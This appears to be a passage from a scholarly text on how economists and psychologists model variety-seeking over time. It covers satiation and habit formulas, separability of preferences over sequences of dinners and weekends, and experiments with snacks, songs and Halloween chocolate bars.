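How her spending on concerts changes in the long run depends on km². If km² is between 1 and 2, the share of her income that she spends on them settles at a fixed level. If km² is somewhat below about 3.57, the share follows a regular cycle. If km² is between about 3.57 and 4, the share may follow a cycle of any length or never repeat, depending on where it starts. The table shows the share as a percentage.

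| Week | km² = 1.8 | km² = 3.2 | km² = 3.9 | km² = 3.9, starting at 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 41 |
| 2 | 43 | 77 | 94 | 94 |
| 3 | 44 | 57 | 23 | 21 |
| 4 | 44 | 78 | 70 | 64 |
| 5 | 44 | 54 | 82 | 90 |
| 6 | 44 | 79 | 57 | 37 |
| 7 | 44 | 52 | 96 | 90 |
| 8 | 44 | 80 | 17 | 34 |
| 9 | 44 | 52 | 54 | 87 |

Every week she chooses the best mix for her current tastes, and nothing in the rule is random. An observer who knows the rule can predict next week's choice from this week's quite well. But the last two columns start one percentage point apart and are 33 points apart by the ninth week. An observer who doesn't know the rule might easily think she chooses at random or likes novelty for its own sake.

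Because km² rises with the square of income, an income 47 percent higher would move her from the first column to the third. Day concludes that, roughly, poor people repeat the same choices, the middle class varies its choices predictably, and the rich choose unpredictably. This pattern is a property of the formula, not an empirical finding about rich people. Day thought that tastes do reverse in this way, but he considered the econometric studies of his time poorly suited to testing this.

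The woman in the example does not foresee how her tastes will change. Day argues that, with limited memory and imperfect arithmetic, she could not work out a fully consistent plan. In simpler cases, people can foresee the change, and the cycle remains. He describes a rich holidaymaker who prefers skiing after a year at the beach and the beach after a year of skiing. The holidaymaker knows this and plans ahead, but still alternates.

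### When satiation wins and when habit wins

Baucells and Sarin combine the two forces by giving each good its own satiation level y and habit h:

utility today = v(y + c − h) − v(y), and tomorrow's y = γ(y + c − h).

The habit changes as before, and v is the square root function with the steeper curve for shortfalls. Only consumption above the habit causes satiation, so someone used to classical music can listen to it all day without tiring of it.

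The two forces can cancel out in a person's choices but still reduce her enjoyment. If α and γ are both 0.5, one glass of wine raises both h and y to 0.5. The next evening, drinking a glass gives her only 0.29 instead of 1.00, but going without would give her −0.71. The difference is still 1.00, so she would pay exactly as much for the glass as she would have the first time.

Baucells and Sarin also consider someone who eats one of three equally good foods each day, with γ at 0.2. She should rotate through all three if α is 0.01 or less, alternate between two if α is 0.05, and always eat the same one if α is 0.1 or more. Their functions give the following totals over ten days.

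| Foods eaten in turn | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6.4 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Two | 8.3 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Three | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.1 |

At α = 0.05, she loses only 0.06 from the first day without a food, because she is still partly satiated. She loses 0.47 from a second day in a row without it, because most of the satiation has worn off but the habit has hardly faded. Alternating between two foods avoids the second day that rotating through three would require.

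These results depend on the length of the plan. Over twelve days at α = 0.05, eating one food throughout scores higher than alternating between two (6.8 against 6.7). As she alternates, her habit for each food grows towards half a portion a day, and she eventually loses more by missing one food than she gains by eating the other. Given enough time, this happens at any α above zero. The thresholds also depend on how much people dislike falling short of a habit, which Baucells and Sarin assumed rather than measured.

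In Baucells and Sarin's earlier example with a better and a worse food, the best plan was to alternate between them for several days and then eat only the better one. They compare this with young people who try many activities and older people who settle on a few, but they support the comparison only with casual observation. When the foods are equally good, which ones a person keeps eating is arbitrary. Two people with identical preferences may therefore become attached to different foods, so inertia can look like a lasting difference in taste.

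Habit can increase the amounts a person consumes without reducing variety. Baucells and Sarin modeled a person choosing how much to eat and which of two equally good foods to eat, with α at 0.05 and a budget of about 100 units for ten days. The best plan alternated between the foods throughout, but the portions grew from 3.8 units on the first day to 19.3 on the last. They expect satiation to matter more over short intervals and habit over long ones, so a person might order a different dish every night while coming to expect better and better restaurants. *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation*, the version they published in 2010, adds that people who underestimate these changes may choose variety in advance but later stay with one good.

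The simple habit formula can be tested against a person's choices. If she drinks one extra glass tonight, an extra α of a glass on every later night would leave her later enjoyment unchanged. So if every future plan includes that extra amount, her ranking of the plans should not change. Kareen Rozen's 2010 axioms for habit formation use this kind of compensation. Rustichini and Siconolfi (2014), in *Dynamic theory of preferences*, gave axioms for habit formation and a taste for variety.

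## Preferences over whole sequences of experiences

People may value tonight's dinner more or less depending on last night's, for reasons such as satiation and habit. Researchers can test time separability without specifying a cause by asking people to rank whole plans.

Suppose two plans for the week have the same dinner on Monday and differ on later days. If preferences are separable, changing the Monday dinner in both plans to another shared dinner does not change how they rank, and the same goes for any other day on which the plans match. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, give the example of a person choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight. Under separability, her choice should not depend on whether she ate Italian food last night or expects to eat it tomorrow.

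A taste for variety over time easily violates this condition. Suppose a man can read or swim each evening and prefers whichever he didn't do the evening before. He then prefers (swim, read) to (swim, swim), and (read, swim) to (read, read). The plans in each pair have the same first evening, so they differ only in the second. No sum of separate values for the two evenings fits both rankings, because the first requires reading to be worth more than swimming on the second evening and the other requires the opposite.

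### From separability to a discounted sum

When Paul Samuelson proposed adding up discounted utilities in 1937, he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize such a sum. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, looked for conditions on a person's ranking of plans that would justify the formula. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, later repaired some technical faults in his derivation. Their version rests mainly on two conditions:

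- The trade-off between today and tomorrow does not depend on what happens afterwards.
- If two plans begin with the same day, dropping that day and moving everything else forward by one day does not change their ranking. This is stationarity.

Applied repeatedly, the two conditions make every set of days separable. With three or more days, and some technical conditions such as continuity, the ranking must then follow a sum with a separate function for each day:

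v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) + …

Stationarity ties these functions together. Two plans with the same first day differ only in v₂, v₃ and so on, and moving them forward by a day must leave their ranking unchanged. So v₂(x₁) + v₃(x₂) + … must rank plans exactly as v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … does. Two sums of this kind give the same ranking only if one is a fixed multiple of the other, apart from added constants. If the multiple is w, then v₂ is w times v₁, v₃ is w times v₂, and the value of a plan is

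u(x₁) + w·u(x₂) + w²·u(x₃) + …

The weight w has to be below 1, since otherwise the distant future would never stop mattering.

In this sum, each day's choice affects only one term, so the best item on a fixed menu is the same every day. Separability without stationarity would let the best dinner depend on the day, as with fish on Fridays, but not on earlier dinners.

Neither Samuelson nor Koopmans thought the assumption realistic. According to Frederick and colleagues, Samuelson expected yesterday's wine to affect today's choice between wine and milk, and Koopmans saw no reason why goods should complement each other only within a single period. Becker and Boyd write that additive utility became dominant because it simplified the mathematics. They survey recursive utility, a more general approach founded by Koopmans, in which a plan's value depends on today's utility and the value of everything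 after it. Recursive utility lets a person's impatience vary with her prospects, but her past still doesn't affect her choices.

### Restaurant and weekend questions

Someone who ranks sequences by a discounted sum, and can use each item only once, should start with the best and finish with the worst. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) point out in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* that she should then also want her standard of living and her health to decline over time, if the lifetime totals are fixed.

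In one study, 95 Harvard undergraduates chose between a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant and one at a local Greek restaurant, and 86 percent chose the French. Of these students, 80 percent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they scheduled both dinners, one in each month, 57 percent put the Greek dinner first. Most of them therefore gave more weight to the earlier month when scheduling one dinner, but to the later month when scheduling both.

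In another question, 48 visitors to a Chicago museum scheduled one weekend with friends and one with "an irritating, abrasive aunt".

| Dates of the two weekends | Chose to see the aunt first |
|---|---|
| This weekend and next weekend | 90% |
| This weekend and 26 weeks from now | 52% |
| 26 and 27 weeks from now | 83% |

Loewenstein and Prelec infer that people put the aunt first on any two consecutive weekends but not when the weekends are far apart, a pattern that no set of weights could explain. The percentages support this less clearly than Loewenstein and Prelec suggest, because a narrow majority put the aunt first even with the long gap. Still, at least ten of the 48 visitors must have put her first in both pairs of consecutive weekends and last in the distant pair.

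These answers conflict with any fixed set of weights. To test separability itself, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 51 museum visitors to choose between plans for five Saturday nights. With dinner at home on the other four Saturdays, 88 percent preferred a French dinner on the third Saturday to one on the first. When both plans also included a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday, 51 percent preferred the French dinner on the first. Under separability, the fifth Saturday should have made no difference, because it was the same in both plans of each pair. At least 20 of the 51 visitors must have reversed their preference. They may have wanted to spread the good dinners out, though satiation with fancy food would have the same effect if it lasted for weeks.

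### A formula for improvement and spreading

Loewenstein and Prelec proposed that people want sequences to improve but also want good events spread evenly. Let U be the total utility of a plan with n periods. After period t, compare what the person would have received at an even pace with what she has actually received:

dₜ = (t/n)·U − (u₁ + … + uₜ).

When dₜ is positive, she has received less than an even share so far and has better things ahead. The value of the plan is

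U + a·(d₁ + … + dₙ) + b·(|d₁| + … + |dₙ|).

A positive *a* means she likes improvement, and a negative *b* means she likes good events spread out. The table applies the formula to the five Saturdays, with a dinner at home worth 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster dinner 2.

| Plan | Total utility | Sum of d | Sum of the sizes of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| French on the 1st | 1 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| French on the 3rd | 1 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
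| French on the 1st, lobster on the 5th | 3 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| French on the 3rd, lobster on the 5th | 3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Without the lobster, moving the French dinner from the first Saturday to the third changes the plan's value by 2a − 0.8b, which is a gain for anyone who likes both improvement and spreading. With the lobster, the same move changes it by 2a + 1.2b, which is a loss if b is negative and its absolute value is more than 1.67 times a.

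To estimate the weights, Loewenstein and Prelec had 52 museum visitors rate all 30 orders of one very enjoyable weekend, two moderately enjoyable ones and two boring ones. The weight a was positive for 77 percent of visitors, and b was negative for 67 percent. The average correlation between the formula's predictions and the ratings was 0.52, compared with 0.38 for a discounted sum that could favour later weekends and 0.08 for one that could not. The formula and the discounted sum each had two adjustable parameters besides a constant, so extra parameters do not explain the better fit.

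The highest-rated order was (1, 0, 1, 0, 2), where 2 is the very enjoyable weekend and 0 a boring one, with an average rating of 7.3 out of 10. The steady rise, (0, 0, 1, 1, 2), scored lower, at 6.1, and the steady decline, (2, 1, 1, 0, 0), scored lowest, at 3.3. The formula overrated every order with two boring weekends in a row, so people seem to care about neighbouring weekends in a way that it doesn't capture.

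A second study, with 57 visitors, tested separability by changing one weekend from boring to very enjoyable. When the last weekend was very enjoyable, the plan beginning (2, 1, 1, 0) rose in the rankings and the one beginning (1, 1, 0, 2) fell, whereas separability requires both to keep their places. Across 36 such comparisons, 14 of the changes were statistically significant, and 13 of those were in the direction the formula predicts.

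The formula is less successful at explaining the dinner choices, which it was meant to explain. Whatever the lobster is worth, the formula predicts that adding it would make someone move the French dinner forward only if their b is negative and larger in magnitude than their a. In the first rating study, at most 13 of the 52 visitors had such weights, whereas at least 20 of 51 visitors reversed their choice of dinner. The samples are small, but Loewenstein and Prelec had expected the typical person to give more weight to improvement than to spreading, and under the formula such a person would never reverse.

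All these weekends and dinners were hypothetical. Loewenstein and Prelec noted that their rating studies included only gains, so the formula may not hold for sequences with losses. They also acknowledged that people who plan to save the best for last may not wait for it when the time comes.

### Variation from one period to the next

Gilboa (1989) replaced separability with a weaker axiom in *Expectation and Variation in Multi-Period Decisions*. In his example, each of four periods brings a high payoff H or a low payoff L, and any change of level makes a plan worse. A person might then prefer (H, H, L, L) to (L, H, L, H), because the first plan has one change and the second has three. For the same reason, she might prefer (L, L, H, H) to (H, L, H, L). Both plans in the first pair have H, L in the middle two periods, and both plans in the second pair have L, H. Changing the middle periods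 reverses her preference about the first and last periods, which no separable formula allows.

Gilboa's axiom requires the ranking to stay the same only when the plans also agree in the periods immediately before and after the part being replaced. Replacing it then changes the ups and downs of both plans equally. The other axioms include a consistent ranking, continuity, and the condition that a higher payoff in one period never makes a plan worse. A ranking that satisfies all of them follows the sum over periods of

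pᵢ·uᵢ + δᵢ·|uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁|,

where pᵢ is the weight on period i and δᵢ is negative for a person who dislikes variation. With H = 5, L = 3, every pᵢ equal to 1 and every δᵢ after the first period equal to −0.2, the plan (H, H, L, L) is worth 15.6 and (H, L, H, L) is worth 14.8.

The five-Saturday question was designed to rule out this kind of explanation. Every plan has the fourth Saturday at home, so adding the lobster on the fifth changes the variation by the same amount wherever the French dinner falls. The weekend ratings also suggest little dislike of variation, since people's favourite order changed level every week. Gilboa was thinking of cases such as a household's standard of living or a firm's output, where changing level is costly in itself.

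Gilboa's formula drops separability but does not explain why someone would choose variety from a fixed menu. A higher payoff in one period never makes a plan worse, so choosing the best item every time is optimal even for someone who likes variation. The same is true under Loewenstein and Prelec's formula, unless the person cares so much about improvement that she would choose to start with something worse.

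Both formulas depend on how good each period is, not on what it contains. Frederick and colleagues distinguish two assumptions. Utility independence means that only the discounted total of utility matters, not its pattern. Gilboa relaxes this assumption, as do Loewenstein and Prelec. Consumption independence means that what a person consumed yesterday does not affect how much she enjoys something today. A person who switches from curry to soup because she had curry yesterday violates it.

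### Remembered experiences

In 1993, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues published an experiment on how people judge an experience after it ends. In one trial, people held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another, they held a hand in for a minute and a half, and the water warmed slightly over the last 30 seconds. Most of them chose to repeat the longer trial. It included all the pain of the shorter one plus more, so adding up the pain at each moment would make it the worse choice. People's memories seemed to depend very little on how long the pain lasted and mainly on the worst moment and the end, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule.

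Loewenstein and Prelec describe related work by Varey and Kahneman on discomfort lasting 2 to 20 minutes. People strongly preferred discomfort that decreased to discomfort that increased, even when the total was the same, and they tended to ignore how long it lasted. Loewenstein and Prelec thought this last finding needed replication.

The peak-end rule gives little reason for variety. If a woman remembers a week only by its best evening and its last, a third or fourth activity in between adds nothing to the memory. The rule also distinguishes how good an experience feels at the time from how good it seems in memory, which a sum of moments treats as the same. A person who chooses to repeat the longer trial picks the one she remembers as better, although she will feel more pain. Someone planning a holiday for another person would have to decide whether to aim for the days the traveller would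 enjoy most or the ones she would remember most fondly.

### Putting the history into the experience

One way to keep a discounted sum is to redefine the experiences it adds up. Curry after curry and curry after soup become two different experiences, each with its own utility. The sum can then represent the preferences of the man who alternates between swimming and reading, because swimming after reading can be worth 5 and swimming after swimming 2. Gilboa notes that economists could likewise include the costs of change in the payoffs, but he warns that this may hide the simple form of his formula.

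The drawback is that separability can no longer fail. A researcher tests separability by changing the part that two plans share and leaving the rest alone. If the description of Tuesday's dinner includes Monday's dinner, she can't change Monday's without also changing Tuesday's.

If the description of each evening includes the whole history, a sum of evening utilities can fit any consistent ranking of plans. The analyst can set the utility of every evening except the last to zero and give the last evening, with its full history, whatever value puts the plan in its place in the ranking. With three activities and nine evenings there are 19,683 possible plans, and this method can put them in any order.

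Restricting the history restores the predictions. If only the previous evening matters, twelve numbers are enough to value all 19,683 plans before discounting, three for the first evening and nine for the possible pairs of consecutive evenings. Such a person always makes the same choice after swimming, as long as many evenings are left. In the long run she must therefore settle into a cycle in which no activity appears twice, barring exact ties. If she kept repeating swim, swim, read instead, the restriction would be wrong. The satiation and habit models also restrict the history, by reducing it to a few stocks.

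A sum of values would still not explain the five-Saturday answers if the description of each dinner were expanded to include only the past. The value of having the French dinner early depended on a lobster dinner still to come, so its description would have to include the future as well.

### Longer periods

An analyst can also let evenings within a week affect one another but treat weeks as separable, giving each possible week a single value and adding up the values. This allows any pattern of variety within a week, and it is a reasonable approximation if the effects of past meals fade quickly. If satiation halves every day, Sunday's curry matters on Monday but hardly at all by the following weekend. But if 90 percent of the satiation remains each day, nearly half is left after a week.

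The earlier problem recurs with weeks, because a person with a fixed menu of possible weeks should repeat the best one forever. The week also has to start on some day, such as Monday, but a second curry in a row may be as unwelcome on Monday after Sunday as on Tuesday after Monday. The dinner questions suggest that people consider even longer stretches, so the analyst might need periods of several months. A sum over such long periods would give very little guidance about what to do on any particular evening.

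Loewenstein and Prelec's own formula preserves a narrower kind of separability. If someone has a fixed set of tasks for one month and a fixed set of leisure activities for the next, the best order for the leisure activities does not depend on the order of the tasks. This simplifies scheduling but does not help in deciding which activities to include.

### Framing

A defender of the discounted sum could argue that the answers depend on how the questions were framed, and there is good evidence that this is partly true. Loewenstein and Prelec found the same pattern when they replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home. Most people eat at home on most nights, so mentioning it hardly changed the actual choice, yet it made them want the French dinner later.

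They also asked 101 museum visitors when they would use two coupons for fancy dinners. With no time limit, the median visitor planned the second dinner after 8 weeks. With a limit of four months this rose to 12 weeks, and with a limit of two years to 26. The visitors with no limit could also have waited 26 weeks, so the deadline seems to have changed the period visitors considered. *Diversification bias* (Read, 1995) likewise reports that people treat choices differently when they make them together rather than one at a time.

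If we treat the answers as framing effects, the discounted sum can still describe what people would want if they saw the choice clearly. But anyone who defends it this way has to explain why people see the choice more clearly when asked about one dinner than when asked about the whole plan. Frederick and colleagues observe that people don't regard these departures from the discounted sum as mistakes, and that they need not violate any principle people think they should follow. Someone who saves the French restaurant for last would probably not change her mind after hearing about stationarity.

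Framing also doesn't easily explain the reversal over five Saturdays, because both questions showed complete five-week plans in the same format and differed only in the lobster.

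## Experiments on why people choose variety

The dinner and weekend questions show that people care how good things are arranged over time, but not why. Experiments can help separate the possible reasons. If people vary their snacks because they tire of eating the same one, longer gaps between snacks should reduce the variety they want. If they are hedging because they are unsure what they will like, a free sample should reduce that desire for variety.

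### Tired of one food

In 1981 Rolls and colleagues published an experiment that many others have since repeated. People taste and rate several foods, eat one until they want to stop, then taste and rate them all again. Liking falls much further for the food they ate than for the others, an effect called sensory-specific satiety. Redden (2015) reports in *Desire over Time*, a review of satiation research, that liking also falls for foods that share the eaten food's flavour, texture, shape or smell. This supports McAlister's idea that people tire of attributes rather than products.

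Fullness can't explain the result, because the eater is equally full whichever food she is rating. Liking can also drop within a couple of minutes, which is too fast for digestion to be the cause, and the drop has little to do with how many calories the food contained. In a later experiment by Rolls and colleagues, people ate over 40 percent more when each of four courses was a different food than when all four were the same, though this doesn't measure how much better off the variety made them.

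It is harder to tell satiation from a wish for change in the rating experiments, because someone who wanted something different would also prefer the foods she hadn't eaten. Either explanation could account for the finding that, after eating M&M's of one colour, people liked that colour less than the others, although colour does not affect the taste.

How long satiation lasts seems to vary widely. People who ate the same macaroni cheese once a week for five weeks did not tire of it, but people who heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times in a row had hardly recovered three weeks later.

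### Pace, memory and labels

Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein tested the effect of pace in *Is variety the spice of life*. They asked 106 members of an online panel to pick their three favourite songs from a list of 21. Each person then heard nine plays, either of their top song alone or of all three in random order. Some people heard the songs back to back, and others had a one-minute pause between them. People enjoyed the mixture more when there were no pauses, but enjoyed the single favourite more when there were. The mixture was only slightly lower in quality than the favourite alone, because all its songs came from the listener's own top three.

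Satiation that fades during the pause explains this reversal. A wish for change for its own sake does not easily explain it, because the mixture offered the same number of changes at either pace. However, the satiation explanation would mean that a minute was long enough for recovery here, which is hard to reconcile with three weeks not being long enough after 20 choruses.

Part of the answer may be that people judge from memory how tired they are of something. Three weeks after hearing the 20 choruses, people enjoyed the song as much as ever if the researchers first asked them to recall other musicians they had heard since. Redden cites several similar findings. People with amnesia satiate less. In another experiment, a fast-running clock made people think less time had passed since they last consumed something, which left them more satiated. Just imagining eating 30 cubes of cheese made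 people enjoy cheese less afterwards.

Labels also affect how quickly people tire of what they consume. Redden gave people identical assortments of jellybeans and labelled each bean either by flavour, such as cherry or lemon, or just as a jellybean. Those who saw the flavour labels tired of the beans more slowly. People also tired more slowly of nature photographs when he sorted them into narrow categories, such as birds and deserts, rather than broad ones. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, Julio Sevilla, Jiao Zhang and Barbara Kahn found in experiments that people tire less of what they are consuming now if they expect variety later.

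These results are hard to reconcile with models that treat satiation as a stock. In McAlister's model, relabelling a cola has no effect. This seemed an advantage, but the jellybean results suggest that relabelling can create some real enjoyment. If so, listing front crawl and breaststroke separately might make a swimmer tire of the pool a little more slowly, even if the swimming itself stays the same. None of the experiments tested whether the benefit lasts once people are used to the labels.

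### Songs people liked less

A person who wants change for its own sake might switch from something she still enjoys to something she enjoys less. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999), in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, report that people do this.

The working paper *A Variety of Effects* (Brown and Feinberg, 2004) describes and reanalyses one of the experiments. Each of 59 people rated 12 popular songs on a 100-point scale and then chose what to hear next 20 times. Ten of these choices were among three songs. The other ten were among six, including three that the person had ranked in the bottom half. People picked the best song on offer 49.9 percent of the time from three songs and 35.3 percent from six. Random picking would have given 33 and 17 percent, so they favoured the best song but passed it over at least half the time.

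People might choose a worse song because the favourite sounds better afterwards. Ratner and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment and found that people did not enjoy a song more after a less preferred one. People might also choose a worse song to avoid tiring of the favourite, like the person in Baucells and Sarin's example who eats the worse food now to enjoy the better one later. This explanation has some support, because mixing in the least favourite song did help preserve enjoyment of the favourite over a long sequence. But in the free-choice experiment, enjoyment did not fall significantly when people chose from the smaller set, so they had little satiation to prevent.

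People may instead choose variety because it improves their memories of an experience. In one experiment, people heard long sequences with many or few of their less preferred songs. They enjoyed the more varied sequences less while listening, but rated them higher in retrospect than they had at the time, which they did not do for the more repetitive sequences. Under the peak-end rule, a varied middle adds nothing to the memory of a week. These results suggest that it can add something, at least when people look back on a sequence of songs. Someone who wants good memories may then have a reason to choose songs she likes less, though the experiments don't show that listeners chose them for this reason.

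They also do not show that people enjoyed the change itself. If people had, we would expect their ratings to rise after a switch. A defender of Givon's account could reply that people rated only the song and left out the pleasure of switching.

Brown and Feinberg argue that the larger set had a benefit that the average ratings don't show. People chose worse songs from that set, which lowered its average rating. After correcting for this statistically, Brown and Feinberg estimate that the same song scored about 12 points higher when people chose it from six songs than from three. This would be a benefit of having more to choose from, rather than of hearing more songs. The estimate depends heavily on the correction, because nobody rated the songs they didn't choose.

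In the same analysis, people were more likely to choose a song the more often they had already played it, the opposite of what one would expect if they wanted change. But the choice equation distinguished only the best available song from the rest. If someone liked her second-favorite song much more than her third, she would keep returning to it, and in the equation this would appear as an effect of having played it before.

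If people need stimulation, the need may vary with how alert they are. People choose less variety when they shop in the morning, which Gullo and colleagues attribute to the body's daily rhythm.

### Hedging against one's own tastes

People may also choose variety because they don't know what they will want. Suppose a woman buys three pots of yoghurt and eats one a week. Each week she wants flavour A with probability 0.6 and flavour B otherwise, whatever she had the week before, so she has no taste for variety itself. A pot is worth 1 to her if it is the flavour she wants and 0 if it isn't.

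If she buys three pots of A, she can expect 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 matches. She could instead buy two of A and one of B, and each week eat the flavour she wants if any is left.

| Weeks in which she wants A | Probability | Matches from A, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 2 |

The expected number of matches is 2.37, so the mixed purchase is much better, because she can wait to see what she wants before opening a pot. If the shop instead wrote a date on each pot and she had to keep to it, two As and a B would bring an expected 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.6 matches, and she should buy three As.

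In 1979 David Kreps worked out when a person's choices between menus look like this. Two of his conditions matter most. The first is that adding items to a menu never makes it worse. The second is that if adding some items to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains it doesn't either. Someone whose ranking of menus meets these conditions behaves as if she will later pick the best item according to tastes she doesn't yet know. For a single week, the menu {A} is worth 0.6 to the woman with the yoghurts, {B} is worth 0.4 and {A, B} is worth 1. If she wanted A with probability 0.95, she would still value having B available but would hardly ever eat it, so her preference for the larger menu is weak evidence of how varied her eating will be.

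A second kind of hedge works even with dates on the pots. Suppose the woman will want the same flavour every week but doesn't yet know which, and the probability that it is A is again 0.6. Choosing three As then gives her either three matches or none, while choosing two As and a B gives her two or one. The mixture still averages fewer matches, 1.6 against 1.8. But if she dislikes risk, and the value of the three weeks to her is the square root of the number of matches, the mixture is worth 1.25 on average and the three As only 1.04. A free taste of both flavours before she chooses would remove this reason for mixing.

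People can also choose variety to learn what they like. Puig describes brand experiments by Tucker and McConnell from the 1960s in which people chose repeatedly among unfamiliar products. They tried everything at first and later alternated among a few favourites. Learning can explain the first stage, but it can explain the second only if they were still learning.

### Choosing ahead and choosing on the day

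Simonson (1990), in *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, compared people who chose snacks in advance for each of three days with people who chose one snack on each day. Of those who chose in advance, 64 percent picked three different snacks, versus 9 percent of those who chose on the day.

Read and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with 378 students in 16 university classes, adding several conditions to test the possible reasons. The students chose from six familiar snacks, including Snickers bars, Oreo cookies and tortilla chips, and received their choices at least a week apart.

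| How the students chose | One kind | Two kinds | Three kinds | Average number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One snack each week | 46% | 46% | 8% | 1.61 |
| One each week, with a reminder of earlier choices | 50% | 34% | 16% | 1.66 |
| All three in advance | 18% | 38% | 45% | 2.27 |
| All three in advance, after tasting every snack | 17% | 38% | 46% | 2.29 |
| All three in advance, with samples to follow | 20% | 45% | 34% | 2.14 |

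Tasting every snack before choosing made no difference to how much variety students chose, which counts against hedging as the explanation. The students had to take each snack on its date, so they could not benefit from waiting to see what they wanted, and the samples should have reduced any remaining doubt about which snack they liked best. The samples are a rather weak test because most students already knew what a Snickers bar tastes like, but students who knew this also had little to hedge against. Expecting samples after the choice made no significant difference either, so curiosity about the snacks does not seem to explain the variety.

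Some students chose a snack each week, knowing from the start that they would make three choices and seeing their earlier choices each time. If people wanted variety but forgot what they had eaten, these students should have chosen more variety than the others. They chose about the same amount, and half of them took the same snack three times, which is hard to reconcile with a strong wish for change from week to week.

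The researchers assigned whole classes to each condition, so differences between classes could explain part of any small effect. The gap between choosing in advance and choosing on the day is probably too large and too consistent for class differences to explain.

People could also end up with variety by choosing carelessly. *Bundle Selection and Variety Seeking* points out that there are 16 ways to pick four flowers one at a time from roses and tulips, and 14 of them include both kinds. A buyer who picks each flower at random would therefore get a mixed bouquet 88 percent of the time. If a florist instead displays one of each possible bouquet, only three of the five are mixed, so a random pick would be mixed 60 percent of the time. The paper reports that such differences affect people's choices, mainly those of people with no strong preference, and that people may also take the options on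 offer as a hint about how much variety is normal.

Students who picked three snacks entirely at random would average 2.53 kinds, more than those who chose in advance. Both groups chose individual snacks, so random picking could explain the difference between them only if choosing on the day made people pick more carefully.

### Imagined boredom

Read and Loewenstein suggest that people who choose in advance overestimate how tired they will be of their favourite because they treat a week as if it were much shorter. They call this time contraction and model it with a CES function in which goods become closer substitutes as the time between consuming them grows.

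Suppose someone values two snacks at 5 and 4. The elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 2 if she eats them together and doubles with every two days between them, so it is about 23 when they are a week apart. Under the CES formula used earlier for the six free hours, she divides her choices in the ratio of 5^(σ−1) to 4^(σ−1), and her favourite gets 99 percent of them. If her tastes are the same but she treats the week as two days, σ is only 4, the ratio is 125 to 64, and her favourite gets 66 percent.

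The order in which students scheduled their snacks supports this idea. Among those who chose two snacks of one kind and one of another, 65 percent of the students choosing in advance put the single snack in the middle, compared with 28 percent of those choosing on the day. Students might choose this order if they expected a snack to put them off the same kind the next week but not the week after. They might also choose it if they liked to spread good things out, as Loewenstein and Prelec's visitors often did with their weekends, so the order doesn't show which explanation is right.

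A more direct test drew attention to the time between snacks. In a survey, 122 graduate students planned snacks for three consecutive days and for three consecutive weeks, some starting with the days and others with the weeks. Those who started with the weeks planned 2.17 kinds for the weeks and 2.22 for the days, as if the time between snacks made no difference. Those who started with the days planned 2.32 kinds for the days but only 1.90 for the weeks. Being asked a second question does not seem to explain this drop, because students who started with the weeks barely changed their answers. When 61 other students made real rather than hypothetical choices for the weeks, the difference was in the same direction, 2.00 kinds against 2.29, but was not statistically significant.

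Read and Loewenstein also repeated the question about visiting friends and the irritating aunt. Among people asked about visits six months apart, 39 percent wanted to see the aunt first if they had just answered the same question about visits a week apart, compared with 75 percent if they had not. Loewenstein and Prelec took the reluctance to see her first when the gap is long as evidence about preferences over sequences, but this reluctance seems to depend on people noticing the gap.

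Kahneman and Snell (1992) compared how bored people expected to get with how bored they got. At the same time each day for a week, people ate a bowl of yoghurt while listening to the same piece of music. On the first day, they predicted that they would like both much less by the seventh. They came to like the yoghurt more, and their liking for the music fell less than they had expected. Redden notes that the yoghurt was unfamiliar at first. People may have predicted satiation correctly but overlooked the effect of getting used to a new food. That effect would not apply to a snack they had eaten for years.

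O'Brien (2019) suggests that people also mispredict their enjoyment because they assume a familiar experience has nothing new left in it. A second visit to the same museum may be more interesting than they expect. Redden cites evidence that people can also make the opposite mistake, underestimating how tired they will become of a product once they own it. They also choose a massage without breaks, although breaks would help them keep enjoying it.

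If people who plan ahead choose too much variety because they underestimate the effect of time, they should stop doing so when there is no gap between items. Galak and colleagues tested this with 70 students, who each heard ten pieces of classical music from a library of nine. Some made a playlist at the start, and others chose each piece just before hearing it. With a two-minute gap between pieces, the planners chose more variety and enjoyed the music less. When the pieces ran back to back, the two groups chose about the same amount of variety, and the planners were no less satisfied.

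The enjoyment ratings make this stronger evidence of a mistake than the snack choices. People who plan ahead can't respond to their mood, which could make them less satisfied even if they predict satiation perfectly. But the planners in the back-to-back group couldn't respond to their mood either, and they showed no sign of being less satisfied. Moods might change more during a longer session, though nine two-minute gaps don't leave much time for that.

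In a third experiment, 138 students chose 16 showings from a library of 12 beach photographs. Students who planned their choices in advance picked about the same number of different photographs regardless of the gap between showings, while those who chose as they went picked fewer as the gap grew from nothing to 90 seconds. The result fits the same explanation but is weaker, and the difference between the groups was significant at the 5 percent level only at 90 seconds.

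### Two houses on Halloween

Time contraction cannot be the whole explanation, because people choose more variety when they make their choices together rather than one at a time, even if nothing else differs. On Halloween in 1993, Read and Loewenstein offered children a choice between two similar chocolate bars, Three Musketeers and Milky Way, at two neighbouring houses. All 13 children who chose two bars at one house took one of each kind, compared with 12 of the 25 who chose one bar at each house.

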